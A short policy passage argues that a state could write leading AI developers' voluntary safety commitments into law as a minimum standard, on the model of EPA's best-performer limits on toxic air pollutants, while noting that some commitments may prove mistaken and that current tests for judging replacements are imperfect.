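A legislature could deal with weak promises by setting a minimum, as the law on toxic air pollutants does. Once EPA has set a limit based on the best plants' performance, those plants can't loosen it by polluting more. A state could take the commitments that most leading developers had made by a certain date, write them into law, and let a company depart from one only if it showed that its replacement was at least as protective. Companies then couldn't weaken the requirement simply by rewriting their own policies. However, some commitments would turn out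 to be mistaken, and regulators would have to judge the replacements with the imperfect tests now available.
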